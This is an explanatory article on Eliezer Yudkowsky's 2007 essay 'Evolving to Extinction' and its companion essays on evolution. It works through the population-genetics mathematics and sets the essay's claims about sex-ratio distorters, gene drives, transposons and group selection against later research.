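# Yudkowsky's "Evolving to Extinction" (2007): its argument, its evidence and its influence

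## The essay and the series it belongs to

*Evolving to Extinction* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He posted it on 16 November 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the mistakes people systematically make. The economist Robin Hanson was the blog's other main contributor, according to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* entry. The essay later became a chapter of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), the book edition of the linked essays known as the Sequences.

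Yudkowsky argues against the belief that evolution works for the good of the species. He asks whether the reader remembers hearing that two rabbits who breed eight rabbits are thereby "contributing to the survival of their species". He answers that natural selection changes how common genes are, and a gene does not become more common because it helps the species. It can become more common while it ruins the species. Biologists still complain about the belief he attacks. *The Meaning of Death*, a review of cell suicide in single-celled parasites, observes that biologists overturned such reasoning decades ago but that it persists, mostly in remarks about cooperation helping a species or population to survive.

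### Gene frequency and the survival of the species

An invented example can explain the vocabulary. Fifty beetles live in a field, and each carries two copies of a gene for shell colour. The gene pool is all the gene copies in a breeding population, so for this gene it holds 100. Suppose 95 of them make the shell brown and 5 make it black. Brown and black are alleles, alternative versions of a gene that can occupy the same place on a chromosome, and the black allele has a frequency of 5 percent. An allele's fitness is the average rate at which it leaves copies in the next generation, relative to the alternatives. If each brown copy leaves one copy on average and each black copy leaves 1.1, the next generation will have an average of 95 brown copies and 5.5 black ones, and the frequency of black will rise to about 5.47 percent. If black eventually replaces brown completely, it has reached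 fixation.

Now add a cost that all the beetles share. Black beetles foul the field, say, and every beetle in it, brown or black, leaves half as many young. The expected numbers drop to 47.5 brown copies and 2.75 black ones. The population has halved, and the black allele still stands at 5.47 percent. Frequency is a ratio, so a cost that falls equally on everyone divides out. In symbols, if p is the frequency of the black allele, s its advantage (here 0.1) and h the shared harm, the new frequency is

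p(1 + s)h / [p(1 + s)h + (1 − p)h]

and h cancels. If the halving continues, the beetles are gone in a handful of generations, and the black allele is on average more common in each of them.

Shared benefits cancel in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" that makes its carrier die to save the entire species from extinction. The survivors all benefit, whether or not they carry the gene, but the carrier dies, so the gene becomes rarer. This cancellation depends on the benefit being spread evenly. If carriers live mostly among other carriers, they get more of the benefit than non-carriers do, which makes selection between groups possible.

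### How the series came about

Yudkowsky's series on evolution grew out of his plan for a single essay, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, about biologists who expected animals to restrain their breeding for the common good. In a comment under that essay, he explained that he had planned to publish it straight after a post of 1 November, but found that he first had to explain how to reason about evolution. He split the explanations off into *An Alien God*, then took *The Wonder of Evolution* out of that to make it shorter. While he was on the topic, he added *Evolutions Are Stupid* and a post on the speed limit of selection, because he often needed to refer to their equations. He then wrote a post on the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, because he kept meeting people whom, in his view, Gould had misled. After that, he returned to group selection.

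That comment predates *Evolving to Extinction*, so it cannot explain why Yudkowsky wrote the essay. He explained that on 6 December in *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, a rueful history of how one planned post had required a month of preliminaries. The planned post concerned people who think they have found a single principle from which all other values follow, including a simple goal that would make an artificial superintelligence safe. The group selectionists were his strongest real example of people misjudging what a simple criterion implies. "Genetic fitness" was itself a candidate for the single principle, and he wrote *Evolving to Extinction* to establish that fitness is not always your friend, which is nearly how the essay ends. This purpose helps explain why he collects cases that should stop a reader admiring fitness but spends little time on how often each of them happens.

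The book gathers the essays in a sequence called *The Simple Math of Evolution*, in a different order from the one in which they were posted. GreaterWrong (2007), an alternative site for reading the LessWrong forum, has an archive with the original posting dates.

| Essay | Posted, November 2007 | Place in the book's sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *An Alien God* | 2 | 1 |
| *The Wonder of Evolution* | 2 | 2 |
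| *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* | 3 | 3 |
| *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* | 7 | 6 |
| *Evolving to Extinction* | 16 | 5 |
| *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* | 17 | 4 |

In the book, the first three essays keep their places and the last three appear in reverse order. *Evolving to Extinction* was published on the blog nine days after Yudkowsky had explained why selection between groups is usually weak. In the book it comes one chapter too early, so readers learn that group selection "ought to favor more girls" than boys, and that it may be holding a destructive mouse gene in check, before he has explained what group selection requires.

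### Design without a designer

*An Alien God* starts from the observation behind William Paley's argument for a creator, that living things look designed. Yudkowsky accepts it and asks what the designs are for. A fox's jaws are good for catching rabbits and a rabbit's legs are good for escaping foxes, but nobody designs a toaster with one part that brings electricity to the coils and another that blocks it. He jokes that a horde of quarrelling gods would explain this better than a single one.

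Yudkowsky explains that there are as many evolutions as breeding populations. Genes that build better hunters spread among foxes, genes that build better runners spread among rabbits, and no "Evolution Fairy" decides which genes ought to spread. For any supposed purpose in nature, one has to ask how the gene's effect puts more copies of that gene into the next generation. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the biologist George Williams, who remarked that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes have rattles for people's benefit. A rattle may well save a hiker, but that cannot be why snakes have rattles unless the hiker's survival somehow produces more snakes with rattles. Perhaps the rattle helps the snake instead, because large animals avoid stepping on it or because a dog bites at the rattle and misses the head.

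The most telling example in the essay is the old elephant that starves once its last set of teeth has fallen out. The elephant will not breed again however it dies, so a gene for an easier death would leave neither more nor fewer copies than a gene for a slow one, and selection does not favour it. The survival of a species, however desirable, often has no effect on gene frequencies either.

Selection also cannot favor a change because it will be useful later. In the human retina, the light-sensitive cells lie behind the nerves, which have to pass back through the retina to reach the brain, leaving a blind spot where they pass through. An engineer could reverse this arrangement all at once, but selection cannot, because a half-reversed retina is blind and every intermediate stage has to work.

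Yudkowsky writes that although mutation is random, selection is not, and that over millions of years the correlation between genes and reproduction produces things as intricate as eyes. He compares evolution here to Azathoth, the blind idiot god of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He later used the term "optimization process" for anything that steers outcomes into a small target region, whether or not it has a mind.

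*An Alien God* sets the evolution of foxes against the evolution of rabbits. *Evolving to Extinction* applies the same reasoning within a single species, where two alleles compete for the same place on a chromosome. Evolution's lack of foresight matters even more there, because an allele that will wipe out its carriers in fifty generations is no less fit today.

### How fast an allele spreads

Selection is simple enough for biologists to calculate how slow it is. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* Yudkowsky gives two of their formulas. One is the chance that a new favourable allele spreads at all:

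probability of fixation ≈ 2s

Here s is the allele's advantage, so s = 0.03 means its bearers have on average 1.03 times as many children as non-bearers. He cites a 1927 paper by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane for this formula. The chance is low because a new allele begins as one copy, which is easily lost, since its carrier may die young or have offspring that all inherit the other allele. Suppose the number of copies that each copy leaves varies at random around an average of 1 + s, following a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent chance events). A line of copies dies out only if the lines from all its daughter copies die out. If P is the chance that a line survives, then 1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P), and when s is small the solution is close to 2s. *The Probability of Fixation of a Slightly Advantageous Allele*, a textbook note from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory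 Press, makes the more general point that when s is small, the variance of the offspring distribution matters but its exact shape hardly does.

The other formula gives the time an allele takes to spread if it survives:

generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N)/s

where N is the population size and ln the natural logarithm. The reasoning behind it is short. Each generation multiplies the ratio of new copies to old ones by 1 + s. That ratio starts at about 1 to N and has to end at about N to 1, so it must grow by a factor of N². This takes ln(N²)/ln(1 + s) generations, and for small s the denominator is nearly s.

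For an advantage of 3 percent in a population of 100,000, the chance of fixation is 2 × 0.03, or 6 percent. The time to fixation is 2 × 11.513/0.03, or 767.5 generations, so Yudkowsky's figure of 768 is right. His other two figures are also right: 875 generations for the same allele in a population of 500,000, and 2,763 for a 1 percent advantage in a population of a million. Population size makes little difference (five times as many animals add only 107 generations), but cutting the advantage to a third triples the time.

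Solving the equations without the small-s approximations changes the results little, giving a 5.8 percent chance and 779 generations. Strictly, N should count gene copies. A population of 100,000 animals with two copies each has 200,000, which raises the essay's 768 generations to 814.

Small populations are a more serious exception. *Fixation of new alleles* gives Motoo Kimura's general formula for the chance of fixation in animals with two copies of each gene as (1 − e^(−4Nsp))/(1 − e^(−4Ns)), where p is the allele's starting frequency. A University of Utah lecture offers the rule of thumb that selection tends to decide the outcome when Ns is above 1, while below that, alleles behave almost as if they had no effect on fitness. Ns is 3,000 in Yudkowsky's example, but it would be 0.3 in a population of ten. In a population that small, a new allele has a 5 percent chance of fixation if it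 gives no advantage and about an 8 percent chance if it gives a 3 percent advantage. Selection therefore does little to spread useful mutations in a species that has shrunk to a few animals.

Even in a large species, a beneficial mutation may take a long time to appear and survive. Yudkowsky estimates that with a million individuals and one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, a particular mutation appears about once in a hundred generations, each time with the same 6 percent chance of fixation. The average wait for a copy that survives is therefore about 1,700 generations, not counting the time it then takes to spread. Adaptations with several parts take longer still, because a gene that is useful only in combination with another gains almost nothing until the other is common. If allele B gives a 5 percent advantage only alongside allele A, and A has a frequency of 1 percent, then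 B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 percent.

Harmful genes can spread much faster. Some of the genes in *Evolving to Extinction* bias the formation of sperm or eggs in their own favor, and Yudkowsky says one of them leaves twice as many copies as its rival. This advantage, s = 1, is far too large for the approximations (2s would be a probability of 200 percent), but the full equations still work. A new allele of this kind has about an 80 percent chance of surviving its early generations, and if it does, it takes over a population with 100,000 copies of the gene in about 33 generations. At that speed, a species that needs a rare second mutation to stop its decline may well go extinct before the mutation appears.

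### Direct and delayed extinction

Yudkowsky uses the phrase "evolving to extinction" in two senses. In the first, which can be called direct extinction, a gene wipes out the population by spreading. His example is a gene on the male sex chromosome of some mice that makes its carriers father only sons. As the gene spreads, females become rarer, and if every male carried it, the next generation would have no females.

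In delayed extinction, the gene does no visible harm while it spreads but leaves the population unable to survive a later shock. Yudkowsky imagines a sexual species in which some members acquire a mechanism that copies DNA without errors. Most mutations are harmful, so their descendants do better than the rest, and they can still pick up the occasional useful mutation from the others by interbreeding. Once every member has the mechanism, no new mutations arise. Ten thousand years later an ice age comes and the species cannot adapt.

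Biologists use the term evolutionary suicide. Kalle Parvinen, in *Evolutionary suicide* (2005), defines it as adaptation that turns a viable population into one that cannot sustain itself. He offers it as an alternative to the usual explanation of extinctions, that the environment changed and the species was unable to adapt. Direct extinction fits his definition exactly. Delayed extinction looks more like the usual explanation, since an ice age is a change in the environment, but the species was unable to adapt because selection had removed the supply of new variation while the climate was still mild.

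Other definitions are broader. In *Approaches to Macroevolution*, David Jablonski uses "evolutionary suicide" for cases where adaptation alone drives a species extinct and for cases where it pushes the species into a state where chance events make extinction inevitable. He treats these as the extremes of a larger class, in which selection among organisms favours a trait that raises the risk of extinction. Biologists have put large bodies in mammals and self-fertilization in plants in that class. Delayed extinction also belongs there, but it is suicide in Jablonski's sense only if the later disaster was inevitable. The abstract of *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks, adaptive dynamics and evolutionary rescue theory* (2013) similarly distinguishes a series of adaptations that gradually reduces a population's size or growth rate from a single adaptation that destroys its viability at once.

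The glossary of *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks* (2018) pairs evolutionary suicide with its opposite, evolutionary rescue, in which a population escapes extinction by adapting quickly. The error-free copying mechanism makes such a rescue impossible, so it harms a species only when the species must adapt to survive.

The two kinds of extinction require different evidence. To establish direct extinction, it is enough to show that the population would have persisted in the same environment without the gene. Delayed extinction is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with a population that kept the alternative allele and survived the same shock.

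## Genes that spread while the species declines

### The sex ratio

In Yudkowsky's mildest case, a species grows more slowly than it could, but its existence is not threatened. Where males do little more than mate, a group could manage with few of them. *Evolving to Extinction* compares two groups on opposite sides of a mountain, in which every mother has four children. In group A, she has two sons and two daughters. Her daughters have 8 children in total, and the 4 girls among them go on to have 16. In group B, she has one son and three daughters. Her daughters have 12 children in total, and the 9 girls among them go on to have 36. Group B therefore has 50 percent more grandchildren and 125 percent more great-grandchildren.

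Group B's arrangement is unstable. Yudkowsky's more lopsided example, with one male per ten females, shows this most clearly. If each female has 11 children, the average male has 110, because every child has one father. A parent with the usual one son and ten daughters then gets 110 + (10 × 11) = 220 grandchildren, while a parent of eleven sons gets 1,210, or 5.5 times as many. Genes for bearing sons therefore spread, and the group loses its faster growth.

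In general, if a fraction m of the population is male, a parent whose children are a fraction x male has grandchildren in proportion to

x/m + (1 − x)/(1 − m)

When m = 1/11, this is 11 for a parent with only sons and 2 for a typical parent. When m = 1/2, it is 2 for every x, so no parent gains by having more of either sex.

Carl Düsing laid the foundations of this argument in 1884, and the geneticist Ronald Fisher published it in 1930. Strictly, selection balances the total effort parents put into each sex. If sons take half as much effort to raise as daughters, selection favours twice as many sons as daughters. Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, added that the argument assumes males compete for mates across the whole population, which he thought unusual in nature.

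Yudkowsky infers from the roughly equal numbers of boys and girls in a maternity ward that individual selection overwhelms group selection in humans. This is weak evidence, because about half of a man's sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, so births would be roughly equal even if selection had never acted on the ratio. Selection can change the ratio only if parents differ genetically in their tendency to have sons. Brendan Zietsch and colleagues looked for such differences in 2020, using 14 million pairs of Swedish cousins. They estimated the heritability of this tendency at 0.00058 (95 percent confidence interval −0.00076 to 0.00196) and concluded that Fisher's principle cannot explain the human ratio.

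Orzack and Hardy (2021), in *Does the lack of heritability of human sex ratios require a rethink*, accept the measurement but reject the conclusion, because a population at Fisher's equilibrium need not have any genetic variation in sex ratio left. They add that the equilibrium may date from the first mammals. Song and Zhang (2024), in *In search of the genetic variants of human sex ratio at birth*, doubt that the measurement could have detected much, because families are so small that the sexes of a parent's children are weak evidence of the parent's underlying tendency. They found one rare variant associated with fewer sons in British data, but could not check it in a second sample and warn that it may be spurious.

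The latest paper in the dispute, *No Evidence of Genetic Basis to Variation in Human Offspring Sex Ratio* (Harper, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues, 2026), favours Zietsch, who co-wrote it. Harper and colleagues found that Song and Zhang had judged the Swedish study by a significance threshold meant for scans of the whole genome. Song and Zhang had given the study less than a 0.1 percent chance of detecting a variant that has a frequency of 10 percent and shifts the chance of a son by ten percentage points. The corrected figure is 90 percent. Harper and colleagues also re-examined 40 simulated conditions and found only three in which Fisher's principle moved the ratio substantially while heritability stayed as low as the data require.

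An analysis of 146,000 pregnancies among American nurses linked a baby's sex to the mother's age, certain genes and the sexes of older siblings, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Biological sex at birth isn't random, study finds*. Lok and Schnitzer (2025) reply in *Sex at birth could well be a biological coin toss* that the patterns fit a coin toss.

If human parents do not differ in this respect, neither individual nor group selection has anything to act on, and evidence from the ward cannot show which is stronger. Other animals provide better evidence. Song and Zhang note that biologists have observed Fisher's principle in the laboratory and in nature, mostly in species without sex chromosomes like ours, such as the Atlantic silverside, a fish whose sex depends on temperature.

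### A Y chromosome that leaves only sons

Fisher's principle applies only to genes that pass through both sons and daughters. A Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so daughters don't help it spread. Hamilton imagined a Y mutation that makes the sperm carrying it always reach the egg first. Males with the mutation have only sons, who all carry it. Biologists call such a chromosome a driving Y.

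Let p be the fraction of males that carry it, and suppose that carriers are as likely to mate as other males. Carriers' children are all sons and other males' children are half sons, so among the sons of the next generation the fraction of carriers is

p′ = p / [p + (1 − p)/2] = 2p/(1 + p)

The odds p/(1 − p) therefore exactly double each generation, however scarce females become. Daughters come only from the other males, so if each female has two offspring, the number of females is multiplied by 1 − p each generation.

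Starting with one carrier, 1,000 normal males and 1,000 females, the expected numbers are:

| Generation | Carriers among males | Males | Females |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3% | 1,001 | 970 |
| 8 | 20% | 983 | 783 |
| 10 | 51% | 834 | 412 |
| 11 | 67% | 621 | 204 |
| 12 | 80% | 341 | 67 |
| 13 | 89% | 121 | 13 |
| 14 | 94% | 25 | 1 |
| 15 | 97% | 3 | 0 |

Hamilton got the same result, with less than one female expected in the fifteenth generation. He called the assumption of two offspring "admittedly severe", but higher fertility would only delay extinction. If each female could raise twenty young and the habitat had room for 1,000 females, their numbers would start to fall in generation 15 and reach zero in generation 19.

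A driving X chromosome, whose male carriers have only daughters, spreads about a third as fast. The population grows at first, because more females produce more births, and collapses only when there are too few males to mate with them all. The review *Selfish genetic elements* credits Sergey Gershenson with pointing out in 1928 that such genes could destroy a species.

### The mouse in the essay

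Yudkowsky states as fact that "some mice" carry the driving Y. He has probably merged Hamilton's model with the t-haplotype, a distorter found in mice. *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans* (Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and colleagues, 2026) places the t-haplotype on chromosome 17, which is not a sex chromosome. The t-haplotype severely impairs the swimming of sperm that carry the ordinary chromosome 17, so a male with one copy passes it to most of his offspring, daughters as well as sons. Yudkowsky's remark that group selection may be keeping the gene rare also fits the t-haplotype, a standard example in debates about group selection.

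The t-haplotype's spread has a limit that the driving Y's lacks. According to Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, a male with one copy passes it to 85 to 95 percent of his sperm, but males with two copies are sterile. Suppose that females with two copies breed normally. Let q be the haplotype's frequency and k its share of a one-copy male's sperm. A fraction 1 − q² of males are fertile and 2q(1 − q) have one copy, so its frequency in the sperm that father the next generation is 2kq(1 − q)/(1 − q²), or 2kq/(1 + q). The haplotype stops spreading when this equals q, at q = 2k − 1. If k = 0.9, its frequency stops at 80 percent, and 64 percent of males are sterile. The species is much worse off, but it still has fertile males and as many females as before.

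Mice do have genes that distort the sex ratio. Baldwin-Brown and colleagues describe two competing gene families, *Slx* on the X chromosome and *Sly* on the Y, but their competition only skews the ratio, and daughters are still born. Mosquitoes would have been a better example for the essay. The one likely case of a driving Y chromosome that Hamilton gave was the yellow fever mosquito, *Aedes aegypti*, in which some males have only sons.

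Some men may carry a weaker driving Y. Baldwin-Brown and colleagues searched Utah family records and found a male line with 60 sons and 29 daughters over seven generations. Of the 26,865 lines, it was the only one that remained significantly male-biased after they corrected for the number of tests. Nobody has yet examined the men's sperm.

### Populations that distorters destroyed

Laboratory populations have died out in this way. In 1977 the geneticist Terrence Lyttle published experiments on fruit flies in which he joined the Y chromosome to a distorter on chromosome 2, so that males carrying the combination had only sons. He put these males in cages with ordinary flies. The carriers left roughly two to four times as many copies as their rivals, and the cages generally ran out of females within about seven generations.

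Price and colleagues' *Polyandry prevents extinction* (2010) tested a natural distorter, a driving X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that can leave a population short of males. Females in some populations could mate with several males, while the others were restricted to one. The University of Liverpool's *Does promiscuity prevent extinction?* reports that five of the twelve single-mating populations died out within 15 generations, the quickest in nine, and that none of the multiple-mating populations did. Distorter males make half as many sperm as normal males. This matters little when a female has one mate, but when she has several, the other males' sperm outcompete theirs. The experiment shows that a natural distorter can destroy a population and that ordinary mating habits can prevent this.

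The most complete collapses come from engineered genes. In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) tested a construct in the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*. It cuts the partner chromosome and gets copied into the gap, so nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it. The construct disrupts *doublesex*, a gene that females need to develop normally. Females with two disrupted copies are sterile, but those with one can still breed, which lets the construct spread. According to the *Second WIN International Conference* report, it reached every mosquito in the cages within 7 to 11 generations, and egg production fell until the populations collapsed. *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* repeated the test in large indoor cages with mosquitoes of mixed ages, and those populations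 died out within a year.

There is less evidence from the wild. *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* cites the crash of a population of the fruit fly *Drosophila neotestacea* in Washington State, which a natural driving X had made all female. That was one local population, and the species survived.

### When suppressors arrive in time

A reader objected in a comment under the essay that if a males-only gene appeared, other mice would evolve a females-only gene, because parents of daughters would prosper once daughters were scarce. Hamilton had already considered a similar response, a mutation on another chromosome that disables the driving Y. Its carriers have daughters again, so it spreads by Fisher's principle. The mutation slows the Y's spread but never stops it, and it hides the Y's effect.

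Selection for such a suppressor stays weak until late, however. In the worked example, a driving-Y father whose children belong to generation 5 would have only 1.6 percent more grandchildren if he had equal numbers of sons and daughters. In generation 10 he would have 51 percent more, and by generation 13 he would have five times as many. If 1 percent of the animals carry a fully effective suppressor from the start, only about 7 percent of females have it by generation 14, when only one or two females are left. A suppressor that does not yet exist is even less likely to arise by mutation within 15 generations, though in a very large population any of several different mutations might work.

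The more young females can raise, the fewer fathers need to carry the suppressor. Once nearly all males carry the driving Y, the population holds steady if females have at least one daughter each on average. If each female raises two offspring, every father must have the suppressor, but if each raises twenty, one father in ten is enough. Rescue is therefore much more likely when females raise many young and the suppressor is already common.

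Lyttle's flies fit this pattern. His distorter destroyed laboratory stocks but did worse against wild-type populations that already carried suppressors. Lyttle's later *Experimental population genetics of meiotic drive systems 3* reports that cage populations normally build up suppressors gradually. One population instead survived by accumulating flies with an extra sex chromosome. A fruit fly's sex depends on its number of X chromosomes, so an egg with two Xs becomes female even if a Y-bearing sperm fertilises it. About 4 percent of the eggs from females with an extra Y had two Xs, enough to supply the population with new females.

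*Aedes aegypti* is an example of a species with a suppressed driving gene. Hamilton noted that its extreme male bias often appears in hybrids between strains, probably because crossing separates the driving gene from the genes that suppress it. He argued that an outbreeding species whose Y is prone to such mutations cannot last long, and suggested that this may be why Y chromosomes have so few active genes. Species with unsuppressed driving Ys would be rare today whether suppressors evolved or the species died out, so we cannot tell how often each happened by counting living species.

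Engineered drives have met resistance too. An earlier mosquito drive, aimed at another fertility gene, spread as predicted for four generations but was declining by the eighth. *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive* attributes the decline to mutations that stopped the drive from cutting its target site but left the gene working. Such mutations are less likely to succeed in *doublesex*, whose target sequence hardly varies between related mosquitoes, probably because most changes to it are harmful. *Engineering resilient gene drives for sustainable malaria control* reports experiments that deliberately sped up resistance to the *doublesex* drive. The researchers used them to predict how fast resistance would emerge, and showed that a drive with several targets can remove resistant alleles.

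A species with no suppressor can survive a driving Y if its animals mate mostly with their neighbours. Hamilton reasoned that the driving Y would then wipe out only the local population, and normal immigrants would refill the area. The essay's joke about mice that learn to fly and migrate depends on this separation, because a single interbreeding population would have no unaffected areas.

### Transposons and perfect copying

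Transposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves into other places in the genome. A parent with more copies passes on more, so transposons can spread even though their insertions often damage genes. Yudkowsky's figures for them are out of date or imprecise. He says they make up about half of the maize genome, but the share was about 85 percent in the reference sequence published in 2009. For Alu, a human transposon, he gives 300,000 to a million copies. The 2001 draft of the human genome contained about 1.1 million, which made up roughly a tenth of the genome. His account of P elements, which spread through the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in the twentieth century, is still accurate. P elements have since spread to the related species *Drosophila simulans*.

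Transposons raise the mutation rate, but Yudkowsky's last example is a gene that reduces it to zero by making DNA copying error-free. Such a gene would leave a species unable to adapt to an ice age. He argues that it would still spread in a sexual species because its carriers avoid harmful mutations and can get useful ones by interbreeding with non-carriers.

The argument is sound, but interbreeding reduces the advantage of perfect copying, because it also gives the error-prone animals undamaged genes from the perfect copiers. If a new harmful mutation lies on a different chromosome from the copying gene, the two have an even chance of separating each generation, so they stay together for an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or about two generations. If each animal has one new harmful mutation that lowers fitness by 1 percent, perfect copying gives a fitness advantage of about 2 percent per generation.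 That is enough for perfect copying to spread in a large population, but it is far less than the total harm those mutations do over the many generations they persist.

In an asexual species, a mutation is inherited together with the copying gene that allowed it. Perfect copying protects a lineage from new harmful mutations but also denies it useful ones, which it cannot get from other lineages. Genes for less accurate copying can therefore spread. In Richard Lenski's experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, strains with greatly raised mutation rates took over three populations in the first 10,000 generations. The raised mutation rates probably spread along with useful mutations they had produced.

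In real organisms, checking and repairing DNA also takes time and energy, so selection stops favouring greater accuracy once the added burden outweighs the benefit. Chance would limit accuracy even if checking and repair took no time or energy. Suppose copying has improved until only one animal in a thousand has a new harmful mutation. By the same reasoning as before, removing the last errors gives an advantage of 0.002 percent. In a population of 10,000, Ns is then 0.2, below the level at which selection usually decides the outcome. The biologist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier, and it helps explain why species with small populations tend to have higher mutation rates. Yudkowsky avoids the problem by supposing that perfect copying arrives all at once.

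Yudkowsky's ice age may also come too soon for the species to have run out of variation. Ending mutation does not remove the variation a species already has, and sex keeps producing new combinations of it. Chance alone reduces variation to about e^(−t/2N) of its original level after t generations in a population of N. With one generation a year and 100,000 animals, 95 percent would remain after ten thousand years, and selection could still adapt the species to the cold. With 1,000 animals, less than 1 percent would remain.

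## Whether selection between groups can save a species

The self-sacrificing Frodo gene cannot spread, because its benefit goes to carriers and non-carriers alike. Such a gene is more likely to spread in a species that lives in small, mostly separate groups of relatives, where much of the benefit goes to other carriers. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* is largely about how small and how separate those groups would have to be.

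### Why foxes do not spare rabbits

Before 1966, biologists such as Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with foxes that live in partly isolated groups and hunt rabbits. Groups that breed freely eat all their rabbits and starve, while restrained groups survive and colonize the empty territory. The biologist George Williams and others objected that an unrestrained fox in a restrained group leaves more cubs than its neighbours. Sinervo adds that groups die out far more slowly than individuals reproduce, so free breeders can take over a restrained group long before it benefits from its restraint.

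Yudkowsky gives the condition for restraint to spread as

C/B < FST

where C is the cost to the animal that holds back, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and FST is the average relatedness between an animal and a neighbour who benefits. The condition follows from counting gene copies. Let p be the frequency of the restraint allele in the whole population, and write F for FST. A gene copy in a neighbour is the restraint allele with probability F + (1 − F)p, which is just p when the neighbours are unrelated. Counting one gene copy per cub, an act of restraint adds B[F + (1 − F)p] − C copies of the allele and B − C copies in total. The allele becomes more common if it gets more than a fraction p of the total change:

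B[F + (1 − F)p] − C > p(B − C)

This simplifies to BF > C, whatever the value of p.

Suppose a vixen raises one cub fewer, and her neighbours can raise three more on the rabbits she leaves uneaten. The ratio of cost to benefit, C/B, is then 1/3. Restraint spreads if the neighbours are her full siblings, with a relatedness of 1/2, but not if they are half-siblings, at 1/4. If their average relatedness is 0.05, they must raise more than twenty extra cubs for the one she gives up. The Frodo gene benefits the entire species, so F is zero and no benefit is large enough for the gene to spread.

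(Population geneticists usually define FST as the share of genetic variation that lies between groups. In animals with two copies of each gene, relatedness is about twice that when FST is small, so on their definition the condition is roughly half as strict.)

Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which altruism lowers an individual's fitness by 3 percent, and a group of only altruists is twice as fit as a group of only egoists. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20 percent of the animals that die.

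| Setting | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| As described | Altruists and egoists coexist |
| Groups of 50 | Egoists take over |
| Cost of 6 percent | Egoists take over |
| Benefit halved | Egoists take over or form a large majority |

These settings favor altruism, but it still disappears if the altruist's loss of fitness doubles. A fox that raises four cubs instead of five loses 20 percent, and Yudkowsky notes that once the loss exceeds 10 percent, altruism can survive only in groups of about five members.

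Yudkowsky says that biologists settled the argument more by observation than by mathematics. By his account, predators did not restrain their breeding, and predator populations crash all the time, though he admits he has forgotten which species the biologists were arguing about. Readers objected that elephants and lions have few young. Yudkowsky replied that a parent may leave more surviving offspring from four big eggs than from eight small ones, which is ordinary individual selection. Williams had shown that apparent cases of restraint closely match what is best for the individual parent.

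### When a group dies with its gene

Group selection can more easily save a species when a harmful gene kills the groups that carry it. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, discuss "Trojan genes", which spread by helping their carriers reproduce but may drive the population extinct because the offspring survive poorly. They suggest that group selection could rescue a population if some groups lack the gene, the affected groups die out completely and no animals move between groups.

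The driving Y wipes out its groups without help, so selection between groups can eliminate it even with a little migration. If each female again has two offspring, the number of females falls every generation by the number who mated with carriers, and each of those females leaves two carrier sons. A group that starts with n females has therefore produced 2n carrier sons by the time the last female is gone. The gene dies out if, on average, fewer than one of them breeds in an unaffected group. That means fewer than one carrier in 20 for groups that start with 10 females, and fewer than one in 2,000 for groups that start with 1,000.

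The mouse t-haplotype may be a natural example. Sinervo reports that its frequency in wild mice is 0.36, while the geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that it would be 0.70 without group extinction. However, females mating with several males also lowers its frequency.

### Wade's flour beetles

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created group selection in the laboratory. He reported the main results in 1976 in *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, the paper that Yudkowsky cites. He published follow-up papers in 1977 and 1979. Each treatment had 48 groups of flour beetles, each starting with 16 adults. After 37 days Wade counted the adults and used some of them to found the next 48 groups. In one treatment he took founders from the largest groups, and in another from the smallest. In the control, every group founded one successor, so only selection within groups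 could act. In a fourth treatment he chose at random which groups died out and which replaced them.

After nine rounds, the groups selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Wade's controls fell from more than 200 adults to about 50, which he attributed to selection within groups. Inbreeding may have contributed, because a line that passes through 16 founders nine times loses about a quarter of its genetic variation. But the large-group lines were at least as inbred, and they stayed near their original size.

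The control result supports *Evolving to Extinction* better than anything Yudkowsky took from the experiment. Nobody had selected for small groups, but the beetles that did best within their groups left groups a quarter of the original size.

Yudkowsky reports that beetles selected for small groups "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" instead of restraining their breeding. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith checked this claim for *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), an essay on Yudkowsky's distrust of nature. In a footnote, he cites a chart in the 1976 paper. By his reading, it shows that adults from the small-group lines ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the controls did, and at about the same rates as adults from the large-group lines. He found nothing about female larvae and wondered whether Yudkowsky had meant another paper.

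The chart gives averages for whole treatments, and Wade explains that populations within a treatment responded differently. His abstract names cannibalism as a partial cause of the differences in group size, along with fecundity, development time and body weight. Goldsby and colleagues say cannibalism was lower in the lines selected for large groups and higher in those selected for small ones. That need not contradict the chart, because flour-beetle larvae also eat eggs, and both larvae and adults eat pupae.

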